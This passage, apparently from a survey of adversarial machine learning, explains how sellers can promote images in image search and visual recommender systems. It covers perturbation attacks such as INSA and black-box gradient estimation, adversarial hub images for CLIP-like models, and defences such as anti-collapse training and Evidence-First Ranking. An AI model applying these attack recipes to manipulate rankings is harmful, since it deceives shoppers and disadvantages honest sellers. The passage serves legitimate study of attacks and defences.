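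Zhou and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why the training works. If a unit in the first layer has weights w₁ to w_k, a perturbation δ changes its input by Σ wᵢδᵢ. Since no δᵢ can exceed ε in size, the largest possible change is ε Σ |wᵢ|. The first-layer weights of the defended digit network were closer to zero than those of the ordinary one, so the same ε allowed a smaller change in each unit's input.

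### Anti-collapse training

In 2021 Zhou and colleagues identified two faults in their first method. The perturbations in step 2 can go in any direction, so a query's vector may land on the far side of a non-match. The loss then pushes the non-match away from the displaced query, sometimes towards where the unperturbed query and its match normally lie. A perturbation may also bring the match closer to the query. The loss for those three images can then drop to zero, so the network learns nothing from an example it would have got wrong without the perturbation.

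Their second method, anti-collapse triplet training, leaves the query alone and gives the other two perturbations a definite direction. PGD perturbs the match c₊ and the non-match c₋ together, so that their vectors move as close to each other as the budget allows:

minimise ‖f(c₊ + δ₊) − f(c₋ + δ₋)‖.

The network then computes the triplet loss with the clean query and the two perturbed images, and the weight update pulls the two images apart again. If the attack succeeds completely, both images are equally far from the query, and the loss equals the margin β, which was 0.2. The examples can therefore be hard but never extremely hard, which keeps training stable.

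This training attack resembles CA+ more closely than the first method did, because a promoted product is a non-match whose vector has moved as close to the query as the correct matches. It is more powerful than CA+ in one respect, since it also moves the match, which a seller usually can't change. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (2021) proposes training against an attacker who pushes images of the same class apart, which is closer to an attack meant to hide a picture.

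The 2021 tests compared both methods with ordinary training, and the attacker again had the defended network's weights. The table shows R@1 on unaltered images and the mean rank, as a percentage, that CA+ reached for one query. A higher percentage means a better defence. The perturbation budget was 77/255 for the greyscale pictures and 8/255 for the photographs.

| Gallery | CA+, ordinary | CA+, largest shift | CA+, anti-collapse | R@1, ordinary | R@1, largest shift | R@1, anti-collapse |
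|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.3% | 6.8% | 33.4% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.0% | 12.1% | 34.7% | 87.6% | 78.6% | 79.4% |
| Birds | 0.0% | 2.7% | 15.5% | 53.9% | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Cars | 0.2% | 1.2% | 18.0% | 62.5% | 30.7% | 43.4% |
| Products | 0.1% | 12.5% | 24.1% | 62.9% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

Anti-collapse training was better than the first method on every gallery, both at resisting CA+ and at ordinary search. On products, the average promoted candidate ranked about 14,500th, compared with about 60th on the undefended network. However, the training still reduced clean R@1 by 15 points on products and 26 on birds.

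The absolute figures depend heavily on the training set-up. The first method held CA+ to 30.7% on digits in 2020 but only to 6.8% in 2021, at practically the same budget. On products it did far better in 2021, with 12.5% at 8/255 against 0.7% at nearly the same budget the year before. The 2021 experiments used a different digit network and training routine, and replaced cosine with Euclidean distance for the greyscale pictures. The 2020 paper had already found Euclidean models harder to defend, which may explain the weaker result on digits but not the stronger one on products. Comparisons between methods within one paper are more reliable than any single percentage.

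Much of the improvement came from a small correction to the first method, which was to stop perturbing the query. When Zhou and colleagues made just this change, CA+ reached only 22.0% on products, with a clean R@1 of 47.2%, both close to the figures for anti-collapse training. The correction was less successful on birds, where CA+ reached 9.4% and clean R@1 was only 13.6%.

Other variants mostly gave up some resistance for better clean retrieval. On products, anti-collapse training with one large perturbation step instead of 32 small ones was much faster and kept clean R@1 at 53.6%, but CA+ reached 15.9%. On birds, training with non-matches only slightly farther from the query than the match gave a CA+ of 21.0% and a clean R@1 of 20.3%. A sampling method that usually chose images farther apart gave a CA+ of 6.8% and a clean R@1 of 39.4%.

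In the attack by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, the inserted image lowered the system's R@10 by only about one point. That figure isn't directly comparable with the losses from this kind of training, but the training probably removes many more correct results than a single promoted image does. Accepting such losses makes sense only if the promotion itself is the harm, as it would be for a marketplace whose sellers can alter their images to rank higher.

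### Transferred images against defended networks

Attacks on a defended network are weaker when the attacker lacks its weights. In 2020, Zhou and colleagues took perturbations from their three ordinary copies of C2F1 and tested them on a copy trained with the largest-shift method. The digits reached mean ranks between 44.5% and 45.3%, where 50% is chance. A direct attack on a defended C2F1 reached about 31%, so the transferred perturbations kept roughly a quarter of the direct attack's gain. Transfers between ordinary copies had kept about half.

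The attacker can recover some of this by defending the surrogate too. A perturbation computed on a second defended copy brought the digits to an average rank of 39.6% on the first, about 54% of the direct gain and the same share as between ordinary copies. Part of the protection against transfer therefore came from the mismatch between an ordinary surrogate and a defended victim, which an attacker can remove by guessing how the shop trained its network. Even so, the digits ranked only 3,960th of 10,000 on average, with a very visible perturbation.

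These figures are for the first training method on digits. In 2021 Zhou and colleagues left for future work whether attacks transfer to strongly defended models and whether a single perturbation can still promote many candidates on them.

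## 2020–2026: promoting product images in recommender systems

Online shops also rank products for customers who haven't searched for anything. A recommender system picks a few products for each user, based mainly on what that user and others have bought, clicked or rated. A new product has no such history, and many systems handle this "cold-start problem" by using the product's picture. Sellers supply these pictures, so they can attack a recommender in much the same way as they can attack an image search.

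### The user's vector as a query

A visually aware recommender computes a vector for each picture and learns one for each user. DVBPR, one of the most frequently attacked systems, scores item i for user u by an inner product:

s(u, i) = θᵤ · Φ(xᵢ).

Here θᵤ is the user's vector and Φ(xᵢ) is the vector of the item's picture. The user sees the items with the highest scores, so θᵤ serves as a query. Training adjusts θᵤ until the items the user bought score higher than the rest. A seller can't see θᵤ, and can't compute it without the purchase records.

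VBPR, an older system, extracts the picture's features f(xᵢ) with a network trained on other images, often a public one such as ResNet-50, and multiplies them by a learned matrix E. It adds terms learned from each item's purchases. A new item has no purchases, so only the picture term θᵤ · E f(xᵢ) distinguishes it from other new items.

AlexRank, the simplest of the three, ranks an item by the average squared distance between its picture and the pictures of the items the user has bought. If mᵤ is the mean feature vector of those purchased items' pictures, this average equals ‖f(x) − mᵤ‖² plus a constant that does not depend on x. AlexRank is therefore an ordinary similarity search with mᵤ as the query.

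### Three levels of knowledge

*Adversarial Item Promotion* (Liu and Larson, 2021) attacked all three systems with 1,000 new products from each of two datasets. Amazon Men has about 34,000 users and 111,000 items of men's clothing. Tradesy, a site for second-hand fashion, has about as many users and 326,000 items. For each user, a first recommender chose 1,000 suitable items from purchase records alone. Liu and Larson then added one new product and one other test item, and the visual recommender ranked all 1,002.

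Their three attackers know different amounts:

- The insider attack, INSA, uses the picture network and all the users' vectors. It changes the picture to raise its total score over all users.
- The expert attack, EXPA, uses the picture network but no user data. The attacker picks a product that sells well, the "hook", and moves his picture's vector towards the hook's.
- The semantic attack, c-SEMA, needs no model. The attacker pastes a picture of the hook beside his own product, with a line of text suggesting that the two go together.

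INSA and EXPA used a budget of 32/255, twice the common one. The table gives HR@5, the share of users whose first five results included the new product. HR@5 corresponds to R@5 in image search.

| System and dataset | Unaltered | INSA | EXPA | c-SEMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexRank, Amazon Men | 0.11% | 83.0% | 0.36% | 0.17% |
| VBPR, Amazon Men | 0.17% | 26.8% | 1.50% | 0.27% |
| DVBPR, Amazon Men | 0.10% | 72.1% | 6.46% | 1.81% |
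| AlexRank, Tradesy | 0.03% | 94.0% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| VBPR, Tradesy | 0.22% | 7.8% | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| DVBPR, Tradesy | 0.11% | 27.1% | 3.84% | 0.05% |

The insider knows the model and, in effect, the queries. On Amazon Men, INSA put the average product in the top five for over 20,000 users, up from about 35 with the unaltered picture. Without the users' vectors, the attacker lost most of this gain. EXPA did best against DVBPR, but DVBPR trains its own picture network on purchases, so an outsider couldn't simply download it. Against the two systems with public networks, EXPA never reached more than 1.5% of users. The choice of hook also matters. The grey coat that Liu and Larson used on Tradesy rarely reached the top five itself, so moving a product closer to it gained little.

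Smaller perturbation budgets were often enough for the insider attack, INSA. In a test with 100 Amazon products, it reached 78.6% of users on AlexRank at a budget of 4/255. On DVBPR, it reached only 0.5% at that budget and needed 16/255 to reach 37.1%.

### Why one image can suit most users

INSA's results seem surprising compared with those of CA+, whose candidates fell in the ranking as the number of random queries grew to ten. This is probably partly because it is easier to make one image score highly against many users' vectors than to make it similar to many photographs.

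On AlexRank, INSA minimises the sum of ‖f(x) − mᵤ‖² over all users, which is equivalent to moving the image towards the average of all the mᵤ. Each user's mᵤ is itself an average, of about 7 items on Amazon Men and 19 on Tradesy. These averages lie closer together than the images that go into them, and they tend to lie some way from any actual product, so an inserted image can be nearer to many users than the existing items are. The attacker has less of this advantage when someone searches with a single photograph, because one inserted image can't be nearer than the existing items to two distant photographs that each have close matches in the gallery.

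In VBPR and DVBPR, an attacker can also promote an item by making its vector longer, because an inner product grows with the length of the vectors. Suppose two users have vectors of length 1 at 0° and 60°, and every existing item also has length 1. No existing item can score above 1. An inserted item of length 2 at 30° scores 2 cos 30° ≈ 1.73 for both users and ranks first for both. No position could do this in the earlier example with two queries on a circle, because all its vectors had length 1. Most image search uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so this method doesn't work there. Liu and Larson don't report the lengths of the promoted vectors, so it is unclear how much INSA relied on increasing them.

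On DVBPR, INSA also reverses the weighting in CA+. INSA maximises the sum of exp(θᵤ · Φ(x)), so the users who already give the picture a high score count most. This suits a seller who only cares about appearing on the first page.

Neither weighting helps a seller who has no sample of the vectors. In text-to-image search, the seller can use proxy queries instead and, if the model is public, compute their vectors. In a recommender, however, θᵤ and E stay private even if the image network is public.

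### Feedback in place of gradients

*A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who knows the public image network, ResNet-50, but not what the recommender does with its output. The attacker makes up for this by observing how the shop's recommendations change in response to new pictures. To target one user, he opens an account and copies that user's purchase history, so that the account receives much the same recommendations.

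The score s depends on the picture p only through its features f, so the chain rule gives

∂s/∂p = ∂s/∂f · ∂f/∂p.

The attacker can compute the second factor on the public network. He estimates the first from trials:

1. Make several random, slightly altered versions of the picture and compute the features of each.
2. Upload the versions one after another and note the score the product gets in the account.
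3. Find a vector g that satisfies ΔF g = Δs, where ΔF holds the changes in the features and Δs the changes in the score. This g is the estimate of ∂s/∂f.
4. Multiply g by ∂f/∂p and move each pixel value by 1 out of 255 in the direction of the result's sign. Then start again.

ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so an exact solution needs 2,048 uploads per step. That version failed because its solution fitted the particular trials too closely. Cohen and colleagues used 32 uploads per step and took the shortest g that fitted the results. Over 20 steps, this took 640 uploads and changed the image by at most 20/255. A smaller version, with 16 uploads in each of 15 steps (240 in all), put the product in the top 20 in about half of the tests. Black-box attacks that estimate the effect of each pixel usually need tens of thousands of trials.

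If the shop shows only a ranking, the attacker replaces the score with 1 − r/N, where r is the product's rank and N is the number of items. This is a crude substitute, but the score's true scale doesn't matter because the method uses only the sign of the gradient.

The researchers tried each attack on 100 pairs of a user and a randomly chosen product. The table shows how often the product reached the user's top 20 on VBPR, in catalogues of about 455,000 clothing items and 225,000 electronics items.

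| What the attacker can see | Clothing | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| All the model's weights | 91% | 60% |
| Scores | 58% | 27% |
| The full ranking | 53% | 27% |
| The top 1% of the ranking | 23% | 50% |

The attack worked on electronics even though pictures improved the recommender's accuracy there by only 2%. Oddly, the attacker did better on electronics with only the top 1% of the ranking than with the full ranking. The method for partial rankings uses extra accounts and a different series of steps, which may help explain this.

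Copying a popular product's picture was far less effective. When Cohen and colleagues gave the product the picture of the most popular item in its category, the product rose thousands of places on average but almost never reached the top 20. A copied picture doesn't give the product the popular item's purchases. EXPA has a similar limit, because at best it makes the picture's vector equal to the hook's.

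Promoting a product to all users was much harder than promoting it to one. The attacker opened 200 accounts, each with a single random item in its history, and at first improved the picture for each account in turn. This failed because a step that helped one account hurt many others. Concentrating on the accounts where the product's score was already highest worked better; INSA has the same bias on DVBPR. With this approach, an attacker who could see only the top 1% of the ranking got the picture into the top 20 for about 1.6% of users.

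The attack also works only if the shop accepts hundreds of new pictures for one product and updates its ranking after each. Liu and Larson suggest that shops stop sellers from changing a product's picture once people have begun to buy it. Limiting changes before that point would make the trials much slower.

### More natural pictures and data about users

*Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* (2023) describes the altered pictures from earlier attacks as markedly distorted and their effect as inconsistent between datasets. It makes its own with a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture by removing noise step by step. *SC-DAG* (2025) also uses diffusion, and criticises earlier attacks for choosing reference images whose content doesn't suit the product.

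*AUV-Fusion* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined diffusion with purchase data. The attacker doesn't know the recommender or the network that processes its images, but can see the purchase histories of 10% of users. The attacker computes vectors for these users, and a small network turns them into a perturbation of the diffusion model's internal representation of the image. This small network is trained to match the users' vectors while keeping the image close to the original.

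The targets were the ten items with the fewest purchases. On VBPR with Amazon Men, AUV-Fusion got them into the top five for 2.05% of users, compared with 0.24% for SPAF, an attack that copies the visual style of popular items, 0.12% for INSA and 0.02% for EXPA. AUV-Fusion's rate was only 0.11% on DVBPR, and with Tradesy it was at most 0.35% on any system. INSA's 0.12% is far below the 26.8% that Liu and Larson measured when the attacker had full knowledge of VBPR. The two tests used different target items, but a gap this large suggests that INSA depends heavily on the attacker knowing the model.

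Ling and colleagues credit the improvement to the users' data, but much of it may come from some general property of the generated pictures that raises their VBPR scores. Without the perturbation computed from users, the diffusion-generated pictures still reached 0.82% of users. When they trained the attack on Tradesy and tested it on Amazon Men, with no Amazon purchase data, it reached 1.88%, nearly as much as before. The tables give no hit rate for the ten unaltered pictures, which would help to test this explanation.

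In a test, 100 volunteers had five seconds to pick the original from each pair of pictures. AUV-Fusion's images were harder to spot than those of the other attacks.

### Covers, compression and ranking without the cover

The best-known defence for these systems, AMR, comes from *Adversarial Training Towards Robust* (2018), which showed that small perturbations could disrupt VBPR's ranking of images from Pinterest. AMR adds perturbations inside the recommender during training. It did not stop Liu and Larson's insider attack, INSA, which reached 74.8% of users on Amazon Men with AMR, compared with 26.8% on ordinary VBPR. JPEG compression and reduced colour depth rarely brought INSA back to the level of an unaltered picture, even at settings that would ruin honest sellers' pictures.

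Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, put a filter in front of the recommender instead. One network tries to restore the clean image and another flags altered images, so the shop doesn't have to change its recommender. The main tests, on two Amazon datasets, use attacks meant to make recommendations worse in general, and a filter that stops those may not stop promotion.

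Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Covers and Titles*, studied new uploads on short-video platforms, which re-encode everything they receive. They simulated the re-encoding with video compression, rescaling, cropping and JPEG. A pixel attack computed with the model's weights put videos in the top 500 for 91.5% of the targeted users before this processing and 0.6% after it. The drop is much larger than the one Liu and Larson found, perhaps because rescaling and cropping shift the pixels as well as blurring them.

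The REAP attack makes visible edits to a video's cover and title, adding captions, stickers, new colours and hashtags, but doesn't change the video itself. It tries up to 200 combinations and keeps the one that most improves the video's ranking for a sample of 500 users. With SigLIP, a public model similar to CLIP, the average video rose by 32.0 percentage points in the ranking, and the share of targeted users who had it in their top 500 of about 20,000 videos grew from 1.5% to 15.2%. When the attacker chose the edit using a surrogate model, without feedback from the platform, the gain was still 24.0 points.

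Most of the gain did not depend on the targeted users' tastes. The video still gained 25.7 points when random words replaced the relevant captions and hashtags, and it rose by 25.6 points for users outside the target group. The attacker therefore needs to know very little about the users, as long as the model over-rewards some visible feature of covers in general. Similarly, in image search, an attacker who found a feature that raises a picture for most queries would not need to guess the queries.

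Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training was a poor defence. On a system that reads both the cover and the video, adversarial training with AMR cut REAP's gain from 29.2 points to 2.4, but it also lowered NDCG@10, which measures how well the first ten results are ordered, by 36%. When the attacker used fonts and keywords that the defence hadn't been trained on, the attack gained 18.9 points, about as much as without the defence.

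Their own defence, Evidence-First Ranking, computes a new video's vector ẑ from its frames, with any text masked, and limits what the cover and title can add:

z = ẑ + γ σ r, with ‖r‖ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ σ ≤ 1.

The vector r comes from the cover and title, and σ is smaller when they don't match the frames. Since the user's vector h has length 1, the score h · z can differ from h · ẑ by at most γ, however the creator edits the cover or title. At γ = 0.02, REAP gained 5.4 points, and the researchers proved that no such edit could gain more than 7.5 points on average. NDCG@10 fell by only 4%. Recall of relevant new videos in the first 100 results rose from 11.3% to 17.0%, but it did not improve on a second dataset.

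A creator can still change the video itself. Replacing 5% of its running time with footage from a popular video gained 3.4 points, and replacing half gained 23.9. The defence also works only if there is something to rank besides the cover. Image search usually has only the seller's photograph, so a shop would need other evidence about the product, such as buyers' pictures, to apply the same idea.

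## 2024–2026: one inserted image for queries the attacker has not seen

CA+ targets queries the attacker already knows, but a seller usually wants to appear in future searches. In December 2024, Zhang and colleagues posted a method that uses a small sample of queries to produce an image that ranks first for thousands of others. The method exploits a known flaw of nearest-neighbour search, which is that some vectors are close to far more queries than they should be, even without tampering.

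### Natural hubs

In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) explained where these vectors, called hubs, come from. They counted how often each point x is among the k nearest neighbours of the other points, and called this number Nₖ(x). Every point has k nearest neighbours, so the average of Nₖ is k. Most counts are fairly close to that average when the points have only a few coordinates, but with many coordinates, a few points have very high counts and others are hardly ever among the nearest neighbours.

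Hubs arise because some points lie nearer the centre of the data than others. Suppose each point has d coordinates, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance from a point to the centre averages d, while the squared distance between two points averages 2d because both deviate from the centre. With d = 100, a typical point is about 10 from the centre and about 14 from any other point, and these distances vary by only about 1. A point slightly nearer the centre than the rest is therefore closer to almost every other point than a typical point is, and it becomes a hub.

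In 3 dimensions, distances vary so much relative to their size that each point in a large dataset has many neighbours closer to it than the centre is. In simulations by Radovanović and colleagues, the rank correlation between a point's distance from the centre and its N₅ count was −0.05 in 3 dimensions and −0.87 in 100.

Real data usually form clusters, and hubs tend to lie near the cluster centres. Radovanović and colleagues examined 50 real datasets and found that in most of them, a point's count depended more on its distance from the nearest cluster centre than on its distance from the overall mean.

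Search across different types of data has the same problem. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) reports that several systems for finding videos from text returned a few videos extremely often and others never. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, study the reverse case, a single text close to many unrelated images. The main test by Zhang and colleagues uses 25,000 captions as queries for a gallery of 5,000 images. An image therefore comes first for 5 captions on average, but the strongest natural hub came first for 102.

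Natural hubs are only somewhat nearer the centre than other points, and the centre itself is almost empty. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found practically nothing close to the overall centre of a database of text vectors, or to the centres of its individual clusters. An attacker who could place a vector in one of these gaps should get a much stronger hub than any that occurs naturally. They tested this on simulated data with a single cluster. A vector at the centre was almost never the nearest neighbour of other points in 10 dimensions, but it was the nearest neighbour of practically all of them in 1,000 dimensions.

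### Aiming at the centre of the queries

Attackers had made adversarial hubs before, for music recommendation, but according to Zhang and colleagues that method needed access to natural hubs and doesn't suit neural embedding models. Their own method starts from any image the attacker likes. It looks for the perturbation that gives the image the highest average cosine similarity to a sample of N queries with vectors q₁ to q_N:

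maximise (1/N) Σᵢ cos(f(x + δ), qᵢ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

This looks like a compromise between N separate goals, as in CA+, but it reduces to a single one. Scale every vector to length 1, so that a cosine is just an inner product, and write u for the image's vector. Let c be the average of the query vectors, their centroid. Then

(1/N) Σᵢ u · qᵢ = u · c = ‖c‖ cos(u, c).

The length ‖c‖ does not depend on the image, so the image with the highest average similarity to the queries is the one whose vector points most nearly in the direction of c. The attacker computes c once and then runs PGD towards it, so each step takes no more computation with a sample of 10,000 queries than with a sample of 10. Liu and Larson's attack on AlexRank simplifies in the same way, with the average of the users' vectors as the target.

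The attacker also needs to know less than for CA+, because the centroid depends only on the queries, not on the rest of the gallery.

However, the new loss does not depend on rank. It gives every query the same weight, whether the image has just missed first place or is 2,000 places down. In the earlier example of two queries on a circle, the centroid points to 30°, where the inserted image came second in both searches because existing candidates were closer. The centroid is a good target only if no gallery images are that close to the queries.

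### One image and 25,000 captions

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, each with five human-written captions. The gallery was the 5,000 test images, and the queries were their 25,000 captions. The attacker had the victim model's weights. To make each hub, the researchers picked a random gallery image, computed the centroid of 100 random captions, and ran 1,000 steps of PGD with a budget of 16/255. They made 100 hubs for each model and added them to the gallery one at a time.

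The table gives the hub's average R@k, then the system's own R@1, which is the share of captions for which the correct photograph came first. OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP and appears here with two image networks. AudioCLIP extends CLIP to sound.

| Model | Hub R@1 | Hub R@5 | Hub R@10 | System's R@1 before | System's R@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 48.4% | 10.9% |
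| OpenCLIP-ViT | 84.4% | 97.9% | 98.9% | 48.5% | 11.3% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 97.6% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 28.3% | 1.4% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 81.4% | 87.5% | 18.8% | 8.8% |

On ImageBind, the adversarial hub ranked first for 21,136 of 25,000 captions, 207 times as many as the strongest natural hub. The attacker had seen at most 100 of these captions. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025), a separate study of document search, produced an image that ranked first for every query on a CLIP model, though not on two newer models.

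The attack shows up much more clearly in the system's own R@1 than in its R@10, because the hub often pushes the correct photograph from first place to second.

Results on AudioCLIP varied widely from hub to hub, with a standard deviation of 18.7 percentage points, compared with about 3 on ImageBind. An attacker with the model and a sample of queries could make several hubs, test them locally and upload the best.

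### Why the centre is close enough

Zhang and colleagues explain the result with three average cosine similarities measured on ImageBind. A caption's average similarity is 0.311 to its own photograph, 0.392 to the adversarial hub, and 0.454 to the centre of all the captions. On average, then, captions are closer to the hub than to the photographs they describe, even though the hub shows something unrelated.

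These figures also show how far the perturbation moved the image towards the centre. If u points at the centre, the formula above gives an average cosine of ‖c‖, so ‖c‖ is 0.454. The hub's cosine with the centre is then 0.392 / 0.454, or about 0.86, which is an angle of about 30°. A random image has an average cosine of 0.014 with texts, so it starts about 88° from the centre. Changing each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255 closed about two-thirds of that angle.

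ImageBind places images and texts in different regions of its vector space, so captions are far from existing images and an inserted image has a lot of room to be closer. By the triangle inequality used earlier for CA+, one image can rank first for two queries only if the distance between the queries is less than r₁ + r₂, the sum of their distances to their nearest existing candidates. Two random texts have an average cosine of 0.219, which puts them 1.25 apart. A caption is about 1.17 from its own photograph, so r₁ + r₂ would be about 2.3 if each caption's nearest candidate were its own photograph. Other photographs are sometimes nearer, but the gallery would need images at a cosine of about 0.8 to both captions before the condition ruled out a shared first place.

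Averages don't show which image ranks first for a particular caption. To rank first, the hub has to score higher than every one of 5,000 images, and on ImageBind it failed to do so for about 15% of captions.

The 85.1% was measured on 5,000 images, and a marketplace may have millions. A larger gallery should make the attack harder, because it is more likely to contain something very close to any given query. Li and colleagues tested text databases of 100 to 100,000 vectors and found that the larger the database, the less often its centre was the nearest neighbour of a stored text or a new query. The decline may be slow, because in their mathematical analysis the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the database's size. Queries and stored items also lie closer together in text search than captions and photographs do, which makes it harder for a hub to be the nearest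 neighbour.

### Sample size, budget and choice of centre

In the experiments, a sample of 100 captions, only 0.4% of the test queries, worked almost as well as a larger one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the captions clustering so tightly that a small sample can locate their centre.

A short calculation supports this. The average of n random captions equals the true centre plus a sampling error, and the expected squared length of the error is (1 − ‖c‖²)/n. With ‖c‖ = 0.454, an image placed exactly at the centre of the sample would do roughly as follows:

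| Captions in the sample | Angle between sample centre and true centre | Average cosine with new captions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63° | 0.206 |
| 10 | 32° | 0.386 |
| 100 | 11° | 0.446 |
| 1,000 | 4° | 0.453 |

An image that perfectly matches one random caption has an average similarity of 0.206 to the other captions, lower than the 0.311 between those captions and their own photographs. An image fitted to ten captions is already closer to the other captions than their photographs are. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 captions raises the similarity by only 0.007. The calculation assumes that the attacker samples at random from the real queries. If the sample comes from elsewhere, enlarging it moves the image closer to the centre of the wrong set.

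Increasing the perturbation budget helped most at the low end. On ImageBind, the hub's R@1 was 62.8% at 8/255, 85.1% at 16/255, 90.5% at 32/255 and 91.5% at 64/255. For a seller who only needs to be among the first ten results, 8/255 was almost as good as the larger budgets, with an R@10 of 96.4%. The small gain from 32/255 to 64/255 suggests that at 32/255 the hub is already about as close to the centre as is useful, and that the remaining captions are closer to a photograph than to the centre.

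Zhang and colleagues also tried other definitions of the centre. A trimmed centroid gave an R@1 of 84.0%, and the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the queries, gave 85.3%. Neither result differs meaningfully from that of the ordinary centroid.

The medoid, which is the caption in the sample closest to all the others, did far worse, with an R@1 of 11.8% and an R@10 of 29.2%. No caption lies near the true centre, presumably because each one describes something specific, which pulls its vector away from the average. The centres of text databases are empty for the same reason. An attacker who copied the most typical query would therefore miss most of the benefit of targeting the true centre.

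### Why photographs make harder queries

The attack was much weaker when the queries were photographs. Zhang and colleagues used CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They put one photograph of each species in the gallery and used 5,724 others as queries. The attacker again had the model's weights and the same budget.

| Model | Hub R@1 | Hub R@5 | Hub R@10 | System's R@1 before |
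|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 5.5% | 62.2% | 87.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 4.1% | 61.0% | 90.7% | 59.5% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 20.0% | 59.4% | 77.7% | 22.0% |
| AudioCLIP | 13.3% | 44.8% | 66.7% | 12.1% |

A place in the top ten was easier to reach in this gallery than in the caption tests, so the R@10 figures are less impressive than their closeness to the caption results suggests. The gallery held only 200 images, so the first ten places were its top 5%, compared with the top 0.2% of the MS COCO gallery. On ImageBind the hub's median rank was about 4, or the top 2%. In a gallery of 5,000 images, with 25 of each species, the top 2% would end at about rank 100, and few users would scroll that far. The hub would drop less if the added images showed unrelated objects such as lamps and shoes, because those are unlikely to rank above it when the query is a bird.

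Zhang and colleagues conjecture that photographs resist the attack because the queries and the gallery lie in the same region of the vector space, where even unrelated images have fairly high cosine similarities.

If a large set of queries has an average pairwise cosine of ρ, then their centroid c has ‖c‖² of about ρ, and its average cosine with the queries is about √ρ. For texts in ImageBind, ρ is 0.219, which gives 0.47, close to the 0.454 that the researchers measured for the captions. For images, ρ is 0.292, which gives 0.54. A hub at the centre of image queries would therefore be closer to its queries than a hub at the centre of captions, but the images it must outrank are much closer too. A caption and its photograph have an average cosine of only 0.311, while two photographs of the same species probably score well above 0.54.

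The differences between models fit this explanation. ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT ranked the right species first for about 59% of queries, and the hub rarely came first on either. It came first more often on OpenCLIP-RN50 and AudioCLIP, which are poor at recognising the birds and so are less likely to place the right picture very close to the query. With only four models, this evidence is suggestive at best.

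On OpenCLIP-ViT, the adversarial hub came first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub. That ratio understates the harm, because the adversarial hub was wrong almost every time it came first, while many of a natural hub's appearances are correct. In the bird gallery, each picture was the right answer to about 28 queries, so a natural hub that came first 100 times could be right up to about 28 times. *NeighborRetr* (2025), a method for training retrieval models, counts a hub's good and bad appearances separately for this reason.

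### Hubs for one subject

A shoe seller has little reason to appear in searches for birds, and an image that turns up in all kinds of searches soon attracts complaints. Zhou and colleagues had not tested promoting an image for a set of similar queries. Zhang and colleagues did so by computing the centroid only from queries on one subject, which produces a concept-specific hub rather than a universal one. Concept-specific hubs are also harder than universal ones to stop with query-bank normalisation, a correction designed for natural hubs.

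The researchers defined a subject in two ways, both on MS COCO with ImageBind. In the word-based version, ChatGPT picked 100 words for visible things from the captions, and for each word the attacker targeted every caption that contained it. In the cluster-based version, the researchers divided the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters of nearby vectors. A cluster can contain captions that share no words, such as "mountain climbing" and "camping". The starting images were random, so they had no particular connection to the subject.

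| Hub | R@1, own subject | R@10, own subject | R@1, other captions | R@10, other captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | 28.6% | 61.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Cluster-based | 100% | 100% | 8.6% | 18.4% |

The attacker fitted each hub to all the captions on its subject, and the researchers appear to have measured its success on those same captions. If so, these results belong with those for known queries, like the CA+ results, and don't show how the hub would do with new captions on the same subject. The universal hub passed a harder test, because the attacker fitted it to only 100 of the 25,000 captions.

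Clusters are easy targets because their members are close together by construction, so the centroid is close to all of them. Captions that contain the same word, however, may describe very different scenes.

The percentages make the cluster-based hubs look more discreet than they were. A cluster has 25 captions on average, so a hub can gain only about 25 first places within its subject. It also comes first for 8.6% of the other captions, or about 2,150 searches. Most of its appearances are thus outside its subject, and these alone are about 20 times the strongest natural hub's total. A word-based hub comes first for only about 50 captions that lack its word.

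The word-based results are hard to reconcile with the centroid argument. The centroid of the captions containing "dog" has a higher average cosine with those captions than any other direction does. A hub fitted to it should be at least as close to them, on average, as the universal hub. Yet word-based hubs ranked first for 28.6% of their own captions, while the universal hub ranked first for 85.1% of all captions. A higher average cosine doesn't guarantee ranking first more often, but such a wide gap suggests that the two tests differed in some other way. If the figures are comparable, a seller who doesn't mind appearing in unrelated searches would reach more people with the universal hub, probably including more of those interested in his product.

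### Queries from another source

In the experiments described so far, the attacker sampled the real queries. Few sellers can see a platform's search log, so Zhang and colleagues also computed hubs from proxy queries and tested them on the MS COCO captions. The proxies were captions of short videos from MSR-VTT, captions of sounds from AudioCaps, and descriptions of birds from CUB-200.

| Source of the attacker's queries | Universal hub R@1 | Universal hub R@10 | Median rank |
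|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO (the real source) | 85.1% | 99.0% | 1.0 |
| MSR-VTT (videos) | 35.8% | 76.8% | 2.7 |
| AudioCaps (sounds) | 10.6% | 41.9% | 17.0 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 4.8% | 23.0% | 42.4 |

Promotion fell sharply as the proxies became less like the real queries. When the proxies were video captions, which mention the same sorts of people, objects and scenes as photo captions, the hub still reached the first ten results in about three out of four searches. Bird descriptions have little in common with captions of street scenes and kitchens, and a hub made with them ranked first for only 4.8% of the 25,000 captions. That is still 1,200 first places, about 12 times as many as the strongest natural hub had.

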